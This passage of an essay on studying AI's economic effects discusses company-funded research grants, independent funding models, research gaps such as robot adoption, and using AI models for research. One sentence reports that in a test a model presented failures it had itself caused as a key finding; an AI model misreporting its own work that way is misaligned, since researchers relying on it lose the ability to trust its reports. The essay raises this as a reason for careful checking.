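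Anthropic's list of topics gives this concern some support, since it includes retention credits, training, income support and a comparison of taxes, but no trial of compulsory notice, human-in-the-loop rules or other limits on adoption. Anthropic does welcome proposals outside the list, and it accepts in its policy framework that governments may need to manage the pace of displacement. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026) asks what the social sciences, which are short of money, stand to lose by taking the $200 million.

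OpenAI's terms create a different problem, because researchers control their design and analysis but must sign a non-disclosure agreement for the data and coordinate publication with the company. The published terms don't specify what happens if the two sides disagree. An article on Tech Policy Press calls small corporate grants for research on AI's harms "grantwashing", because underfunded studies produce inconclusive results that make a harm look doubtful. That criticism applies less to Anthropic's grants, which are large enough to pay for conclusive studies.

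Company-funded research doesn't always reach conclusions that suit the funder. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that the OpenResearch trial paid out, according to the University of Toronto. OpenAI's chief executive had long supported basic income, but the researchers still reported that recipients worked less.

The US government and vehicle makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980 to study air pollution under an independent board. Industry groups had disputed research linking fine particles to early deaths, and in 2000 the institute's reanalysis broadly confirmed that research. AI companies could help fund a similar body and give it access to their usage data, leaving the board to choose the projects and publish the results.

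### What hardly anyone is studying

Physical automation is the largest gap. None of the directions Anthropic lists for its fund concerns robots, and OpenAI wants projects that use data about its own tools. Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a study, *What work can robots do?*, but it concerns robots' capabilities, not their adoption.

A government that subsidises robots could learn a lot at little extra cost. If 300 nursing homes applied for 100 subsidised lifting robots, it could allocate them by lottery and, a year later, compare staffing, injuries and pay between the homes that received one and those that did not. It should also track other kinds of robots besides humanoids. According to the Windfall Trust, Amelia Michael of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that industrial robots will be more useful if factories reorganise around them. If so, a register of humanoids would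 miss most of the change.

Another serious gap is that nobody has measured adjustment capacity, on which Levy Yeyati's conclusions depend. Researchers could estimate it from payroll records by following everyone who loses a job in a mass layoff. If people took much longer to find work in places where many others had lost jobs that year, the records would show roughly how much job loss it takes before people start queuing for work.

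Poorer countries have even less evidence to draw on. Most exposure scores rely on an American task database that has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who help build AI systems. Lund and colleagues warn that the scores can't be applied everywhere because education and formal employment differ too much between regions.

### Using AI to do the research

AI can speed up some of this work. Iacono produced the audit of 40 studies in two days with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The model suggested studies, compared dates, did calculations and drafted text, while Iacono checked the sources and made the decisions. Nobody produced the same audit without AI, so the time saved is unknown.

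AI tools are most useful where a person can check the answer quickly. A model could list the loopholes in a draft bill by playing a tax adviser whose client wants to avoid a robot tax, and a lawyer can confirm each one in minutes. Models can also turn a bill into code for a tax simulation, or rerun an old analysis when new data arrive. Careful checking is essential because, in Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented failures it had caused as a key finding.

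Simulated people are much less trustworthy. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as if it were various Americans. The average answers resembled those of real people, but the individual answers varied too little, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. A simulated claims clerk would be even less reliable on a question like whether to retrain after a third layoff in five years, because few real people have faced that choice and written about it.

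Simulated economies have a similar weakness. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained software agents to gather wood and stone, trade and build houses, while another program learned to set their taxes. The taxes it found balanced equality and output better than a standard formula, but only in that simulation. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, notes that the link between a model's test scores and its performance in real work can shift quickly. A simulation fitted to past data may therefore fail when officials need it.

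A model's developer may also have an interest in the answer. A finance ministry that used Claude or ChatGPT to design an automation tax would be relying on a company that might have to pay it. The ministry could put the same question to models from several developers, including an open-weight one on its own computers, and examine where they disagree, though this wouldn't reveal a bias that all the models share.
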